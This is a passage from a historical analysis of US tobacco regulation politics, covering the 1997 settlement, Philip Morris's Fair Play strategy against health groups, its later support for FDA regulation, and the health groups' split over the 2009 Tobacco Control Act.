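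Pertschuk's career made him favour compromise. As a Senate aide in the 1960s he had fought to get warning labels through Congress, and he knew how slowly Congress acted against the industry. He believed Matthew Myers could win reforms that had been unimaginable a few years earlier.

Pertschuk was also close to Myers, and he did not interview Glantz, whom he presents as Myers's main opponent. In *Smoke in their eyes*, a review in *Tobacco Control*, Shatenstein calls the book an "impassioned defence of Myers". Shatenstein's main criticism is that Pertschuk does not properly examine Myers's secret decision to meet the heads of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds on 3 April 1997. Many allies felt betrayed and would no longer follow Myers. On this view, Myers helped cause the division that Pertschuk blames mostly on others.

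Pertschuk's explanation of the Senate defeat has a more serious problem, because even a united movement would probably have lacked the votes. Washington Monthly's reviewer partly supports him by noting that the industry had reduced its demands during the negotiations, eventually to a yearly cap on damages and some limits on punitive damages. Some of ENACT's members might have accepted those terms, but the companies walked out even though the bill still contained a cap.

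### Givel and Glantz's comparison

*The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry* (Givel and Glantz, 2004) compared the global settlement's terms with later laws, regulations, settlements and court judgments to assess whether it had been a missed opportunity. It found that advocates had since achieved many of the policies in the agreement and had gone beyond several of them, with FDA regulation the main exception.

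There is good evidence for the gains. Between 1998 and 2008, twenty states raised their cigarette taxes by at least $1 a pack, on top of the MSA charge. According to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Tobacco Settlement Has Failed to Clear the Air* (2003), only California banned smoking in indoor public places in 1998, but by 2003 four more states did, and three others had bans that exempted only bars. The number of communities that restricted smoking in public had risen by more than 20 percent, to about 1,650. The documents were online, and smokers could still bring class actions.

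Glantz had been a leader in the fight he was judging, and the comparison favours his side in two ways. It treats all the terms as equally important, although authority over a product that killed 440,000 Americans a year mattered far more than a ban on branded T-shirts. The word "many" also does not rule out other losses, including the penalties for youth smoking, the ban on human figures in advertisements and the money reserved for helping smokers quit.

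The comparison also shows only that these policies came after the deal failed. Many of them could have been adopted if it had succeeded, since the 1997 agreement would not have preempted state taxes or indoor smoking rules. When the states signed the MSA, some advocates feared that it would remove the pressure for higher taxes, but taxes went up anyway. *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies* estimates that they were about 10 cents a pack higher than they would otherwise have been. The MSA did not stop the local campaigns that Glantz valued, so the 1997 deal might not have either. The clearest benefit of rejecting that deal was that smokers kept the right to bring class actions and seek punitive damages, but appeals courts overturned the largest class verdicts.

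### The cost of delay

Givel and Glantz's comparison counts a policy as a success even if it arrives ten years late, without accounting for the effects of the delay. The MSA's price rise came 17 months after the June agreement. If that agreement would have kept about 500 young people a day from starting to smoke, the delay led to about 260,000 more smokers. This is an upper limit, since Congress would have needed months to pass a law and some of those who started would soon have quit.

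FDA authority took much longer. At 440,000 deaths a year, smoking killed about 4.8 million Americans in the eleven years between the defeat of the McCain bill and the 2009 Act. A law passed in 1998 could have saved no more than a small fraction of them, because most had smoked for decades, but one percent would be 48,000 people. Whether earlier regulation would have saved that many depends on how the FDA would have used its powers, which neither Pertschuk nor Givel and Glantz could know.

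Rejecting the McCain bill is easier to call a mistake than rejecting the June 1997 agreement, because the bill would have given the FDA stronger powers and did not ban class actions. Congress later used the bill's FDA language as a basis for the 2009 Act, according to a history of tobacco litigation from HHS, the federal health department. Losing the bill was a setback for public health, but the health groups had more influence over what happened to the 1997 agreement, which would have restricted smokers' legal rights in return for weaker FDA powers than the bill offered. Rejecting that agreement was reasonable at the time, because a federal court had just upheld the FDA's authority and a tougher bill still seemed possible.

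## Why Philip Morris began to support regulation, 1995 to 2004

In 1995, as the FDA was claiming authority over cigarettes, Philip Morris began Project Sunrise, a plan to restore the social standing of smoking and of the company. It meant to continue the plan until at least 2006. A presentation from 1995, apparently by Ellen Merlo, the vice president for corporate affairs, warned that the declining acceptability of smoking "may prove our biggest challenge". Merlo's department feared a future in which smoking was the "solitary vice" of a small group of "downscale" Americans. Nearly everything known about the plan comes from internal papers made public through lawsuits against the industry.

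### The Fair Play strategy

The Sunrise staff imagined several ways American politics and society might develop by 2006 and drew up seven strategies to prepare for them. One, "Fair Play", aimed to make the tobacco control movement less effective by reducing its money, credibility and unity, which the planners thought were the sources of its strength. In a 1996 memo, Joshua Slavitt, the company's policy issues director, argued that rapid success had given advocates a "sense of invincibility" and that they might therefore not notice efforts to "accelerate turf wars and exacerbate philosophical schisms", for example between groups concerned with secondhand smoke and groups concerned with children.

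Under the strategy, Philip Morris would first build a database of every tobacco control organisation, covering its leaders, funders, budget and plans, and use it to rank the groups from "moderate" to "extreme". No known document defines "moderate". Slavitt's examples suggest it meant groups that wanted to keep cigarettes away from children but did not campaign against the industry.

The company would then offer the moderates money or a partnership, ideally on laws against selling cigarettes to minors. Slavitt expected the company to gain from either answer. If a group accepted, the company could advertise the cooperation, and if the group refused, the company could question its real aims.

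Partnerships would also help Philip Morris isolate the other advocates. The planners expected these advocates to say that any law the company supported was too weak. One memo therefore recommended collecting their past statements, so that the company could point to measures in the law that they had once demanded. Ellis Woodward, the director of issues management, told the board that advocates' motives ranged "from altruism to outright greed" and that the company would divide them along those lines. Groups busy defending themselves would have less time to work on legislation.

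To reduce the movement's funds, Slavitt proposed that friendly legislators hold hearings on waste in tobacco control programmes. He also wanted campaigners against AIDS, breast cancer and other diseases to compete for the same public money. According to one planning document, groups under financial pressure might "think pragmatically about accepting our offer". To damage the movement's credibility, the company would publicise its links to trial lawyers and portray its leaders as prohibitionists who would target alcohol and red meat next.

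### How much of the plan the company carried out

Between 1997 and 1999, consultants studied the groups' funding, tax status and priorities, monitored their press conferences and email lists, and entered the results in a searchable database called "Common Ground".

Philip Morris's attempts to build relationships had mixed results. In 1998 the national office of 4-H, a youth organisation, accepted the company's money for an anti-smoking programme, but many state and local clubs rejected it under pressure from tobacco control groups. Philip Morris concluded that it should approach local groups first, because critics would find this harder to "detect and sabotage". In 1999 it approached local offices of the Cancer Society, the Heart Association and the Lung Association. It was turned down in Ohio, but its staff reported that others were willing to talk about youth programmes. The Robert Wood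 Johnson Foundation, whose grant had launched the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, declined to meet the company.

There is less evidence of attacks on the groups' funding. In 1996 a Kentucky congressman asked the tax authorities to examine the Campaign's tax-exempt status, and an internal company presentation implied that the company had encouraged a federal investigation of the group. The company's files also contain a draft of another congressman's letter requesting an investigation of the Heart and Lung Associations. But in 1997 the company's consultants doubted that they could cut federal money for anti-smoking programmes. The company carried out little of its planned media campaign. Its files include articles it appears to have written about advocates' supposed extremism, but no newspaper seems to have printed them.

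These gaps may reflect the limits of the archive as much as the company's conduct. The archive held some seven million poorly indexed documents, and the companies may have destroyed or concealed others. After the settlements of 1998, executives also knew that anything they wrote might become public. The last documents that mention Sunrise or Fair Play date from 2000, either because the company had replaced the plan or because its staff had become more careful.

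Philip Morris probably did not cause the 1997 split. Health groups already disagreed about lawsuits and negotiating with the industry, and Slavitt's memo proposed exploiting existing disagreements. But with such a plan, Philip Morris could gain from working with health groups even if no law resulted, which made its later offers hard for the groups to judge.

### The public turn of 2000

Philip Morris began to reconsider regulation while it was still fighting the FDA in court. On 1 October 1998, less than four months after the McCain bill failed, the company lawyer Mark Berlind made the case for federal rules in a 23-page memo, according to Roll Call's *How Philip Morris, Tobacco Foes Tied the Knot* (2004). Berlind compared cigarettes with guns, alcohol and gambling, and noted that even with guns the government "largely leaves it to consumers to discern the riskiness". A company presentation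 in 1999 concluded that it would be "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions, such as how to measure whether a new product reduced harm. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), who studied how cigarette companies tried to influence a scientific report on less harmful products, cite the presentation as evidence that companies were preparing for regulation while resisting it in public.

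The company announced its new position around the beginning of March 2000, three weeks before the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco. It denied that it had reversed itself. According to *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Feder, 2004), Philip Morris said it had opposed the 1996 rule because regulating cigarettes as medical devices would have forced the FDA to ban them. It now wanted a new law written for cigarettes. This explanation was consistent with its argument in court, but the companies had also fought the McCain bill, which contained a separate chapter for tobacco. They had objected mainly to that bill's cost and its weak protection from lawsuits, and neither issue arose in a bill that dealt only with the FDA.

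On 2 March five health groups, including the Campaign, the Cancer Society and the American Medical Association, set the company three tests: stop contesting the FDA's authority, support the FDA provisions of the 1998 Senate bill, and end advertising that reached children, such as ads in magazines with many young readers. Randolph Smoak of the AMA called the 1998 provisions "the minimum standard for meaningful regulation", according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Public Health Groups Call on Philip Morris to Support Meaningful FDA Regulation* (2000). Public health officials had been less satisfied with those provisions in 1998, when they feared that the industry would use them to delay every new rule in court, but the provisions looked much better after the Supreme Court's decision.

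### What the company told the public and its board

The fullest study of the company's motives is McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*. They found about 3,000 relevant documents, most from 2000 and 2001. Philip Morris tested its public explanations before giving them in detail. Members of twelve focus groups found it more believable that a cigarette company wanted regulation for business reasons than for ethical ones. In an internal memo, the company then chose "stability, predictability and uniformity" as core messages, along with the need to ensure that only informed adults smoked.

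Predictability may still have been a real motive, since the company had just been through six years of lawsuits and changing federal claims. But its public statements are weak evidence of this, because it chose them for how they sounded. One of its examples was also misleading. Steven Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, said that printing different warning labels for fifty states would be an "operational nightmare", according to California Healthline's *Philip Morris Wants FDA Tobacco Regulation*, but the labelling law of 1965 already prevented states from requiring their own warnings.

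Parrish gave the board a broader explanation in March 2001. He said that supporting regulation was part of a programme called Societal Alignment, meant to make Philip Morris USA a normal, legitimate corporation and end its isolation. The company also considered some regulation inevitable, and thought the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a more acceptable law than a later Democratic one. The railroad executives in Gabriel Kolko's history had reasoned the same way.

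In a national poll that the company commissioned that month, the share of people with an unfavourable view of Philip Morris fell from 50 to 35 percent when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. The poll measured an immediate reaction, which might have faded or changed once people heard from critics. It also found that 63 percent agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. That belief would benefit a cigarette company commercially, so even a strong law would carry a risk for health groups.

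Other polls for the company were less informative. In one, voters chose between no further regulation (53 percent) and regulating the industry almost out of existence (41 percent). They were then offered a compromise close to the company's own proposal, and 70 percent accepted it. Placing the proposal between two extremes probably increased support for it. The company's lobbyists used such figures to persuade Democrats that limited regulation was the sensible choice.

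### The white paper and its limits

Philip Morris published its terms in a white paper in March 2001. The table compares those terms, along with priorities from the company's internal documents, with the bill it endorsed three years later.

| | Philip Morris's position in 2001 | The bill it supported in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to cigarettes | Allowed if adult smokers would still enjoy the product | Allowed if appropriate to protect public health |
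| Banning cigarettes or removing all nicotine | Not by the FDA | Only by Congress |
| "Light" and similar terms | Companies could keep using them | Only with FDA approval |
| Advertising | The MSA's limits, with no new ones on marketing aimed mainly at adults | Most of the FDA's 1996 rule, with power to go further |
| Products sold as less harmful | Judged by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged also by whether they would encourage smoking or discourage quitting |
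| Warnings | Text only, on 25 percent of the pack | Larger and more explicit |

Philip Morris and the health groups disagreed about how the FDA should judge less harmful products. A cigarette that cut each smoker's risk by a tenth would pass the company's test, but it could still increase the total number of deaths if its advertising persuaded many people to keep smoking who would otherwise have quit. The health groups wanted the FDA to count both effects. They had the example of "light" cigarettes, which smokers had bought for decades in the belief that they were safer. The National Cancer Institute reported in November 2001 that these cigarettes had not reduced the harm. Philip Morris refused to drop the term and said it described taste and reported tar.

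One of the company's main conditions, which did not appear in the white paper, was that Congress keep the 1965 law's bar on state warnings. Courts had held that the same clause blocked some smokers' claims for damages. In early 2000 the staff of Bill Frist, a Republican senator from Tennessee, drafted a bill that would have repealed the bar. John Scruggs, the company's chief lobbyist, reported telling Frist's staff that the company would do "everything in our power to kill this bill" if the repeal stayed in.

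Matthew Myers called the white paper "a major retreat" from the terms of the 1997 global settlement, in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Campaign Opposes Philip Morris' Cynical FDA Proposal* (2001). He was right that the settlement had gone further on nicotine and advertising, but the companies were offering those concessions in exchange for broad protection from lawsuits. The principles that Redhead and Feder list from the white paper include no such protection, so Philip Morris was also asking for less in return.

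### The Davis and Frist bills

Two Republican bills came close to the company's terms. Frist introduced one in 2000 and again in 2001, and Representative Tom Davis of Virginia, where Philip Morris had its main factories, introduced the other in June 2001. Frist had also written the FDA provisions of the McCain bill. The Campaign and two of the charities said they would gladly support those provisions, but that Frist's new bill was weaker than even what the companies had accepted in 1997. Davis (2001), in *National Youth Smoking Reduction Act of 2001*, told the House that his bill gave the FDA "comprehensive, effective authority".

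The Cancer Society, the Heart Association, the Lung Association and the Campaign sent every member of Congress a letter against the Davis bill. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Public Health Groups Express United Opposition to Davis FDA Bill* (2001) gives four main objections:

- To restrict a kind of advertising, the FDA would have to prove in court that it directly caused children under 18 to use tobacco.
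- The FDA could not stop companies from using terms such as "light" and "low tar", even if they misled smokers.
- The FDA could not order changes that made cigarettes unacceptable to adult consumers.
- New products would only have to be no more dangerous than existing ones.

The objection about consumer acceptance was the strongest. If the FDA ordered a change and smoking then fell slightly, a company could use the fall as evidence that smokers had rejected the new cigarette, so a rule that reduced smoking would be easier to challenge than one that had no effect. Philip Morris tried to reassure the staff of Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, that the FDA could remove harmful substances as long as the taste did not change significantly. That hardly answered the objection, because the courts would still have to decide how much change was significant.

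The groups also pointed out that the sponsors, Davis and Frist, chaired the committees that raised money for Republican candidates for the House and the Senate. Philip Morris had given Republicans $8.1 million between 1992 and 2001, compared with $1.4 million for Democrats. The money does not prove that the company bought the bills, but there is better evidence that it helped promote them. In June 2001 Parrish told the Washington Post that Philip Morris had "significant problems" with the Davis bill and did not support it. Yet the company's public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points for Davis, a letter seeking co-sponsors, and answers to journalists' questions. When Berlind admitted in August that the company preferred the two bills, a consultant at the firm advised that he "would still not concede the obvious".

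Open support from Philip Morris would have made the bills look like the industry's work, so the company had a reason to keep its distance from them. It found its rivals' opposition useful for the same reason. One of its lawyers told a congressman, "It's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed," because this would keep the effort from looking "pro-tobacco".

In 2002 the health groups united behind a bill by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine, an Ohio Republican. Its text was almost identical to the FDA provisions of the McCain bill. Philip Morris said this bill did not differ significantly from the ones it preferred, and Myers asked why the company did not simply endorse it. Congress did not act on any of these bills.

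### The talks of 2003 and 2004

Another attempt at a compromise, led by Senator Judd Gregg, broke down in October 2003, and each side blamed the other. Philip Morris said the health groups had insisted at the last minute that the FDA have the power to ban cigarettes. Myers called this "completely false" in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry* (2003). He said the groups had offered wording that reserved that power for Congress. The draft they rejected used vaguer language, which companies could have cited to challenge orders to remove harmful substances. The draft would also have stopped states and cities from restricting local tobacco marketing and weakened the FDA's 1996 rule.

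Myers's account is more convincing, partly because it is more specific. The final bill also left any ban to Congress and still won the Campaign's support, so the question of a ban probably had not divided the two sides.

DeWine's office then restarted the negotiations. According to Roll Call, few health advocates would deal with Philip Morris directly. Paul Billings of the Lung Association said there was "just no benefit to working with them". The Campaign's representatives spoke to the company's lobbyists several times and met them at least once, without telling their allies. Neither side wanted to telephone the other, so intermediaries arranged the calls. Myers later said the talks had helped him understand the other side's concerns.

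He had angered many advocates in 1997 by talking secretly with the industry, and now he had done it again. The 1997 bargain included smokers' right to sue. This time the talks concerned a federal agency's powers, and the four main health groups were free to reject the result. But secrecy again kept other advocates from objecting until the terms were nearly settled.

Philip Morris made the main concessions. It dropped its opposition to the 1996 rule and retreated from its 2001 positions on "light" cigarettes, warnings and the test for less harmful products. The Campaign accepted that only Congress could ban cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero, although in 2000 it had criticised Frist for making nicotine "a political decision". William Corr, the Campaign's executive director, told Roll Call that his side had "not wavered" and that Philip Morris had shifted. He exaggerated, but his account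 describes the overall change in positions fairly well. Michael Siegel, a Boston University professor, argued that a health group had no reason to put compromises in a bill except to keep the company's support.

DeWine, Kennedy, Davis and Waxman introduced the new bill on 20 May 2004. The Campaign and Philip Morris both declared their "enthusiastic" support. Myers and Berlind passed each other without speaking as they left the press conference.

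### Success in the Senate and failure in conference

On 15 July the Senate voted 78 to 15 to attach the bill to a corporate tax law, the first time either house had voted to give the FDA authority over tobacco. The amendment also paid tobacco farmers to give up their production quotas under the old price support system, so the margin is weaker evidence of support for the FDA than it appears. The Campaign itself attributed the margin to support from both health groups and growers. CBS News reported that the payments would total $12 billion, funded by the companies. The other major cigarette companies preferred the version the House had passed, which paid farmers $9.6 billion at taxpayers' expense and did not include FDA regulation.

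A committee from both houses had to reconcile the two versions, and on 6 October it rejected the FDA provisions. Four members from tobacco states, including Senator Mitch McConnell, voted against an extra $2 billion for farmers because the proposal included FDA authority, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco-State Lawmakers Vote Against $2 Billion More for Growers* (2004). The final law gave the farmers $10 billion. To end the threat of a filibuster, Senate leaders allowed a separate vote on the FDA bill, which passed on 10 October but had little chance in the House, according to California Healthline's *Senate Approves Corporate Tax Bill Without FDA Tobacco Regulation Provision*.

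McDaniel and Malone think Philip Morris probably knew that the bill would fail, given its connections in Congress. If so, the company could have claimed credit for supporting a strong law without having to obey it. They cite no document to support this, and the archive contained none of the company's papers from 2004 when they searched it. The company supported the bill again in 2005 and still backed it when it became law, which makes a bluff less likely.

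Philip Morris did, however, use its association with health groups much as Fair Play had proposed. Soon after the bill failed, a senior executive told a public meeting that the company had "partnered" with the leading health organisations. The organisations wrote to demand that it stop calling itself their partner. When the bill returned in March 2005, Altria's website linked to the Campaign's press release, according to *Philip Morris and Health Groups Applaud Re-Introduction of FDA Tobacco Legislation* (2005). The health groups could not stop the company from pointing out that both supported the same bill.

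### Image, lawsuits and market share

Improving its image is the company's best-documented motive. Parrish cited it to the board as a reason, and a consultant told the company's lobbyists in March 2001 that rivals' opposition would let Philip Morris stand out as "a good corporate citizen". But image may have mattered less than the evidence suggests. McDaniel and Malone searched for papers containing "societal alignment", the name of the image programme, as well as "FDA" and "regulatory strategy". Many of the papers they quote came from public relations staff, who would naturally describe a policy in terms of reputation.

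Reputation also mattered because of the lawsuits. Jurors who thought Philip Morris had reformed might award smaller damages, and in 2003 Myers accused the company of advertising its new image for this purpose. When the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering, Philip Morris cited its support for FDA regulation as proof that it had changed. The company was also determined to keep the 1965 clause, which blocked some claims. This is stronger evidence that it cared about liability, because it pursued that aim in private and gained no public credit.

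The company also hoped to sell cigarettes that exposed smokers to fewer toxins. It wanted the FDA to let it advertise the lower exposure at once and claim a lower risk later, once long-term evidence showed less disease. An FDA label would have made such claims far more believable than the industry's own word. The company therefore had a commercial reason to want regulation even if it did not harm competitors. Health groups feared that the claims would discourage people from quitting.

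Philip Morris's competitors saw a simpler motive, which was to protect its lead in the market. Philip Morris had about half of the market, and R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard together had about 43 percent. The competitors argued that if nobody could advertise freely, smokers would stay with the brands they already knew, above all Marlboro. Reynolds called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The reasoning is plausible, and Roll Call reports that Philip Morris executives wanted to protect the company's dominance, but it quotes no internal document showing this.

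Philip Morris's demands suggest that freezing market shares was not its main motive at first. If it had been, the company would probably have welcomed tight advertising limits from the beginning. Instead, in 2001 it opposed any limits that went beyond the MSA, and it accepted the 1996 rule only during the later talks. Market share may explain why that concession hurt it less than it would have hurt Reynolds.

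## The second split: health groups and the 2009 Tobacco Control Act

The bill that Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids both endorsed in 2004 became law in 2009 without major changes. It left smokers free to sue, so the issue that had divided health groups in 1997 hardly arose. This time the groups disagreed about whether a law that suited the largest cigarette company could also reduce smoking.

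### What the law allows and forbids

The *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) created a separate set of rules for tobacco, so the FDA could regulate cigarettes without relying on a law that required it to ban unsafe products. The agency can adopt a measure it finds "appropriate for the protection of the public health". It must consider the whole population, including whether the measure would lead more smokers to quit or more non-smokers to start.

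| Subject | What the FDA may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of cigarettes | Order companies to reduce or remove harmful substances | Ban all cigarettes, or all products of another type, such as pipe tobacco |
| Nicotine | Order any reduction short of zero | Reduce it to zero |
| Sales | Restrict how companies and shops sell tobacco | Require a prescription, raise the minimum age above 18, or stop one kind of shop from selling tobacco in person |
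| Advertising | Restrict it as far as the First Amendment allows | Go beyond that limit |

The Act's conditions on product standards were looser than those in the global settlement. The settlement would have made the FDA prove that a change was feasible and would not create significant demand for contraband, whereas the Act only requires the agency to consider evidence on both points. A standard normally takes effect at least a year after the FDA publishes it, or two years if farmers would have to change their methods substantially. The FDA must also choose a date that minimises economic loss and disruption to trade, as far as public health allows.

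Congress itself banned cigarettes with a distinctive flavour such as strawberry, clove or chocolate, starting three months after the Act became law, but exempted menthol. Companies could no longer claim lower risk without the FDA's permission, and the Act counted the words "light", "mild" and "low" as such claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), written shortly before the final votes, the bill also required larger and more explicit warnings and ordered the FDA to reissue most of its 1996 rule. Part of that rule resembled a Massachusetts ban on outdoor advertising near schools that the Supreme Court had struck down in 2001, so the Senate version required the FDA to adapt that part to the decision.

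States and cities kept their power to restrict the sale and use of tobacco, but could not set their own product standards. Congress also loosened the 1965 labelling law so that states could limit the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, though not its content. States still could not require their own warnings on packs, a restriction that had been one of Philip Morris's main conditions. The Act did not affect pending lawsuits or cap damages. Congress added that the Act should not "establish a precedent with regard to any other industry".

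### Myers's defence

Myers (2007) reported in the *Tobacco Control* article *FDA legislation* that 63 major health organisations and more than 300 state and local ones supported the bill. Supporters had reviewed it again after Philip Morris announced its position, and had decided to judge it by whether it would save lives. Myers pointed out that the company had also appeared to support the international tobacco treaty and limits on smoking in films, and that no one had dropped those causes as a result.

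Judging a bill by its text works best when the text determines what will happen. Most of this bill gave the FDA powers that it might or might not use, and Philip Morris had spent years studying how regulation would affect its business. The company's support was therefore evidence of the bill's likely effects, though weaker evidence than the text.

Myers also argued that because every other tobacco company opposed the bill, most of the industry must have thought it would hurt them. This argument is less persuasive, because rivals would also have opposed a bill that helped Philip Morris at their expense, and they complained that this one did.

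The comparison with the bills Philip Morris had preferred in 2001 supported Myers's argument better. The new bill dropped the Davis bill's protection for "light" labels and its ban on changes that made cigarettes unacceptable to adult smokers. The Congressional Research Service confirms that this ban had been a key demand of the industry. The new bill also let the FDA order companies to remove a harmful substance without first proving that this would reduce disease. Myers concluded that the health groups had been consistent and that Philip Morris had changed its position.

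Myers was only partly right that the bill was also stronger than the McCain bill of 1998. The McCain bill would have let the FDA move to ban cigarettes or eliminate nicotine, subject to review by Congress, while the new bill barred the FDA from doing either. Myers defended the new limit by saying that no public health leader credibly recommended a ban and that states could still impose one. The limit on nicotine mattered less than it seemed, because the FDA could still reduce nicotine to a level that did not cause addiction. Myers was also wrong that the entire public health community had supported the 1998 bill, since Save Lives, Not Tobacco had objected to its liability terms.

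### Concessions to Philip Morris

According to *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2007), health groups had long held that a weak FDA law would be worse than none because companies could challenge every rule in court and use regulation as a defense against lawsuits. The opponents thought this bill was that weak.

The Senate HELP Committee's *The Need for FDA Regulation of Tobacco* (2007), the record of a hearing on 27 February that year, lists 13 statements and letters in favour of the bill and 12 against. Supporters included the three national charities, the American Medical Association, the former FDA commissioner David Kessler and the chairman of Philip Morris. A coalition called Faith United Against Tobacco also supported the bill, which makes this close to a literal case of Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. The opponents were mostly individual researchers and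 small groups, along with a task force of the American Association of Public Health Physicians and the convenience stores' trade association.

One opponent, the tobacco document researcher Anne Landman, wrote in PR Watch's *The Untold Story* that it was practically an axiom that whatever benefits Philip Morris's profits is bad for public health. She also objected that the Campaign had negotiated privately with the company while leaving out surgeons general, Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights and others who had long fought the industry.

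The axiom fails if a company can gain at its competitors' expense. Barker, who thought the bill would help Philip Morris, pointed out that tighter advertising limits might increase the company's market share while shrinking the overall market. Landman's complaint about the talks is harder to answer. The Senate did hear opponents in 2007, but by then the main terms were three years old, and changing them risked losing Philip Morris's support.

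One of the terms she criticised was the ban on raising the minimum age above 18. She told the Senate that a higher age was important for getting cigarettes out of high schools. But the ban applied only to the FDA, so states could still set a higher age, and Congress ordered a study of raising it.

Michael Siegel of Boston University doubted that the advertising limits would survive in court. In *Written Statement of Michael Siegel, MD, MPH* (2007), he told the committee that he had worked in tobacco control for 21 years, including two at the CDC. The next day, he wrote on his blog that the Supreme Court would probably reject any meaningful restriction on advertising, and that the Campaign was therefore making false promises. The Congressional Research Service also said that the ban on outdoor advertising near schools would probably fail. It reported a wider concern among some legal experts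 that the Court might reject a narrow restriction as ineffective and a broad one as excessive.

If courts struck down part of the law, the rest would remain in force. But the advertising limits were among its least certain benefits. Alan Blum, another opponent of the bill, doubted that anything short of a near-total ban would reduce youth smoking much.

### A false seal of safety

Blum, a professor of family medicine at the University of Alabama, said in *Testimony of Alan Blum, MD* (2007) that the bill could become known as the "Marlboro Protection Act". He feared that FDA standards would persuade people that cigarettes had become safer. He said that more than 95 percent of smokers bought filtered brands in the false belief that filters protected them, and that at least one early filter contained asbestos. Patients proudly told him they smoked Carlton because it had only one milligram of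 tar. He expected smokers to assume the problem was under control if the FDA removed a few of the 40 or so cancer-causing compounds in smoke.

Siegel had made a similar prediction in *New Research Suggests FDA Tobacco Regulation Would Be Enormous Victory* (2005). He expected that an FDA "stamp of approval" would make cigarettes seem less harmful, and that state legislators would stop funding tobacco control because they would think the FDA had taken care of it.

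Congress responded by restricting what companies could say. It found that claims of FDA approval would mislead consumers, and Myers said the latest version of the bill would prevent such claims. The restrictions covered the companies' messages, but not news reports or smokers' assumptions. The critics had some evidence for their fear from Philip Morris's own 2001 poll, but none that this effect would outweigh the benefit of ending "light" labels.

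Siegel and Blum also objected that a company could advertise lower exposure to a toxin without proving that fewer smokers would fall ill. Barker gave the example of a cigarette with less cyanide, and wrote that its effect on disease would be irrelevant. But the bill would require a company to show that the lower exposure was reasonably likely to reduce harm substantially, and that the product was likely to benefit the population as a whole. Approval would last five years at a time, and the company would have to monitor the results. Smokers might still confuse lower exposure with lower risk. Barker cited a survey in which a quarter of smokers who could name a reduced-exposure brand believed that such products were less harmful.

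The critics were mostly wrong about lawsuits. Blum said the bill "completely removes the risk of litigation for fraud", but it contained no such protection. The Supreme Court had also ruled, in *Altria Group v. Good*, that federal labelling law did not stop smokers from suing under state law over deceptive "light" labels. Siegel expected companies to tell courts that they already obeyed the FDA and needed no further punishment. That argument might reduce some awards, but the Act did not require courts to accept it. State programmes had little funding left to lose, because by Blum's count only four states were spending the recommended minimum.

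### An overburdened agency

FDA Commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach opposed the bill. In October 2007 he warned that the agency had no expertise in ordinary tobacco products and that the bill would not provide enough money in its first years. Barker, then a law student, argued that the FDA was failing to carry out its existing duties. Public confidence in the agency had fallen from 80 percent in the 1970s to 36 percent in 2006. If tobacco regulation failed, he wrote, health groups could try other tactics, but the FDA might need decades to recover.

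Barker also thought that the list of factors the FDA had to consider would give companies grounds to sue. If the agency ordered a 50 percent cut in nicotine, for example, Philip Morris could argue that the change would harm current smokers and increase demand for smuggled cigarettes. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit would take the agency's time and might discourage it from issuing another rule. But Christopher Banthin and Richard Daynard, whom Barker cites, expected courts to defer to the FDA. Daynard's view deserves some weight because he was a veteran of the lawsuits against the industry.

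Manufacturers would pay for the FDA's tobacco work through fees, which partly answered the concern about money. The agency had no power over cigarettes at the time, so if companies delayed a rule in court, smokers would be no worse off than before.

Barker and Blum thought the effort would do more good elsewhere. Barker pointed to California, which spent more than any other state on reducing smoking and had the second-lowest smoking rate in the country, at 13.5 percent. But the bill did not stop states from running their own programmes to reduce smoking. The Institute of Medicine concluded in May 2007 that strengthening existing measures would reduce smoking somewhat, but that larger and more lasting reductions would require stronger federal regulation.

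There was more reason to doubt that the FDA could make cigarettes less deadly. Landman noted that the companies had secretly tried to remove harmful chemicals, apparently without much success. Smoke contains more than 4,000 compounds, and the Congressional Research Service thought it might take years to show that removing any one of them would improve public health.

Reducing nicotine avoided this problem, because the FDA would not need to know which compounds caused disease if fewer people became addicted. But Blum and von Eschenbach expected smokers to smoke more intensely to get the same dose. Supporters replied that if the cut was large enough, smokers could not make up the difference and might find it easier to quit.

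### How many lives

Siegel complained that the bill's supporters never estimated how many lives it would save and spoke only of "countless" lives. "You cannot count them because they do not exist," he wrote, in a statement that Barker quotes. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Testimony Before Senate HELP Committee in Support of FDA Regulation* said only that the bill had "the potential to save many lives".

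Congress said in the Act's findings that halving tobacco use by minors would keep well over 10 million children from becoming daily smokers and save more than 3 million of them from early death. Senator Edward Kennedy had told the 2007 hearing that more than 6 million of the children then alive would die from tobacco at current rates, and 3 million is half of that. Congress gave no reason in the finding to expect that the Act would halve tobacco use by minors.

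Still, the Act could do a lot of good even if its effect were much smaller. If deaths fell in proportion, cutting youth smoking by 1 percent would prevent about 60,000 early deaths. The critics had no estimate. Blum predicted that the bill would lead to more smoking than there would be without it, but he didn't say how much more. With no reliable figure on either side, the choice of whether to support the bill depended largely on whether one trusted the FDA to use its powers well.

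### The menthol exemption

More than three quarters of African American smokers smoked menthols, compared with about a quarter of white smokers. Menthol brands made up over a quarter of a $70 billion market, so the menthol exemption protected more than $17 billion in yearly sales. According to the Congressional Research Service, many people saw the exemption as a compromise to secure Philip Morris's support. It also protected Newport, the leading menthol brand, whose maker, Lorillard, opposed the bill.

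The Campaign and the three charities kept supporting the bill with the exemption. The sponsors argued that the FDA could ban menthol later if it found a ban would protect public health. The National African American Tobacco Prevention Network rejected this argument and withdrew its support in 2008. That June, seven former federal health secretaries from both parties urged Congress to ban menthol too.

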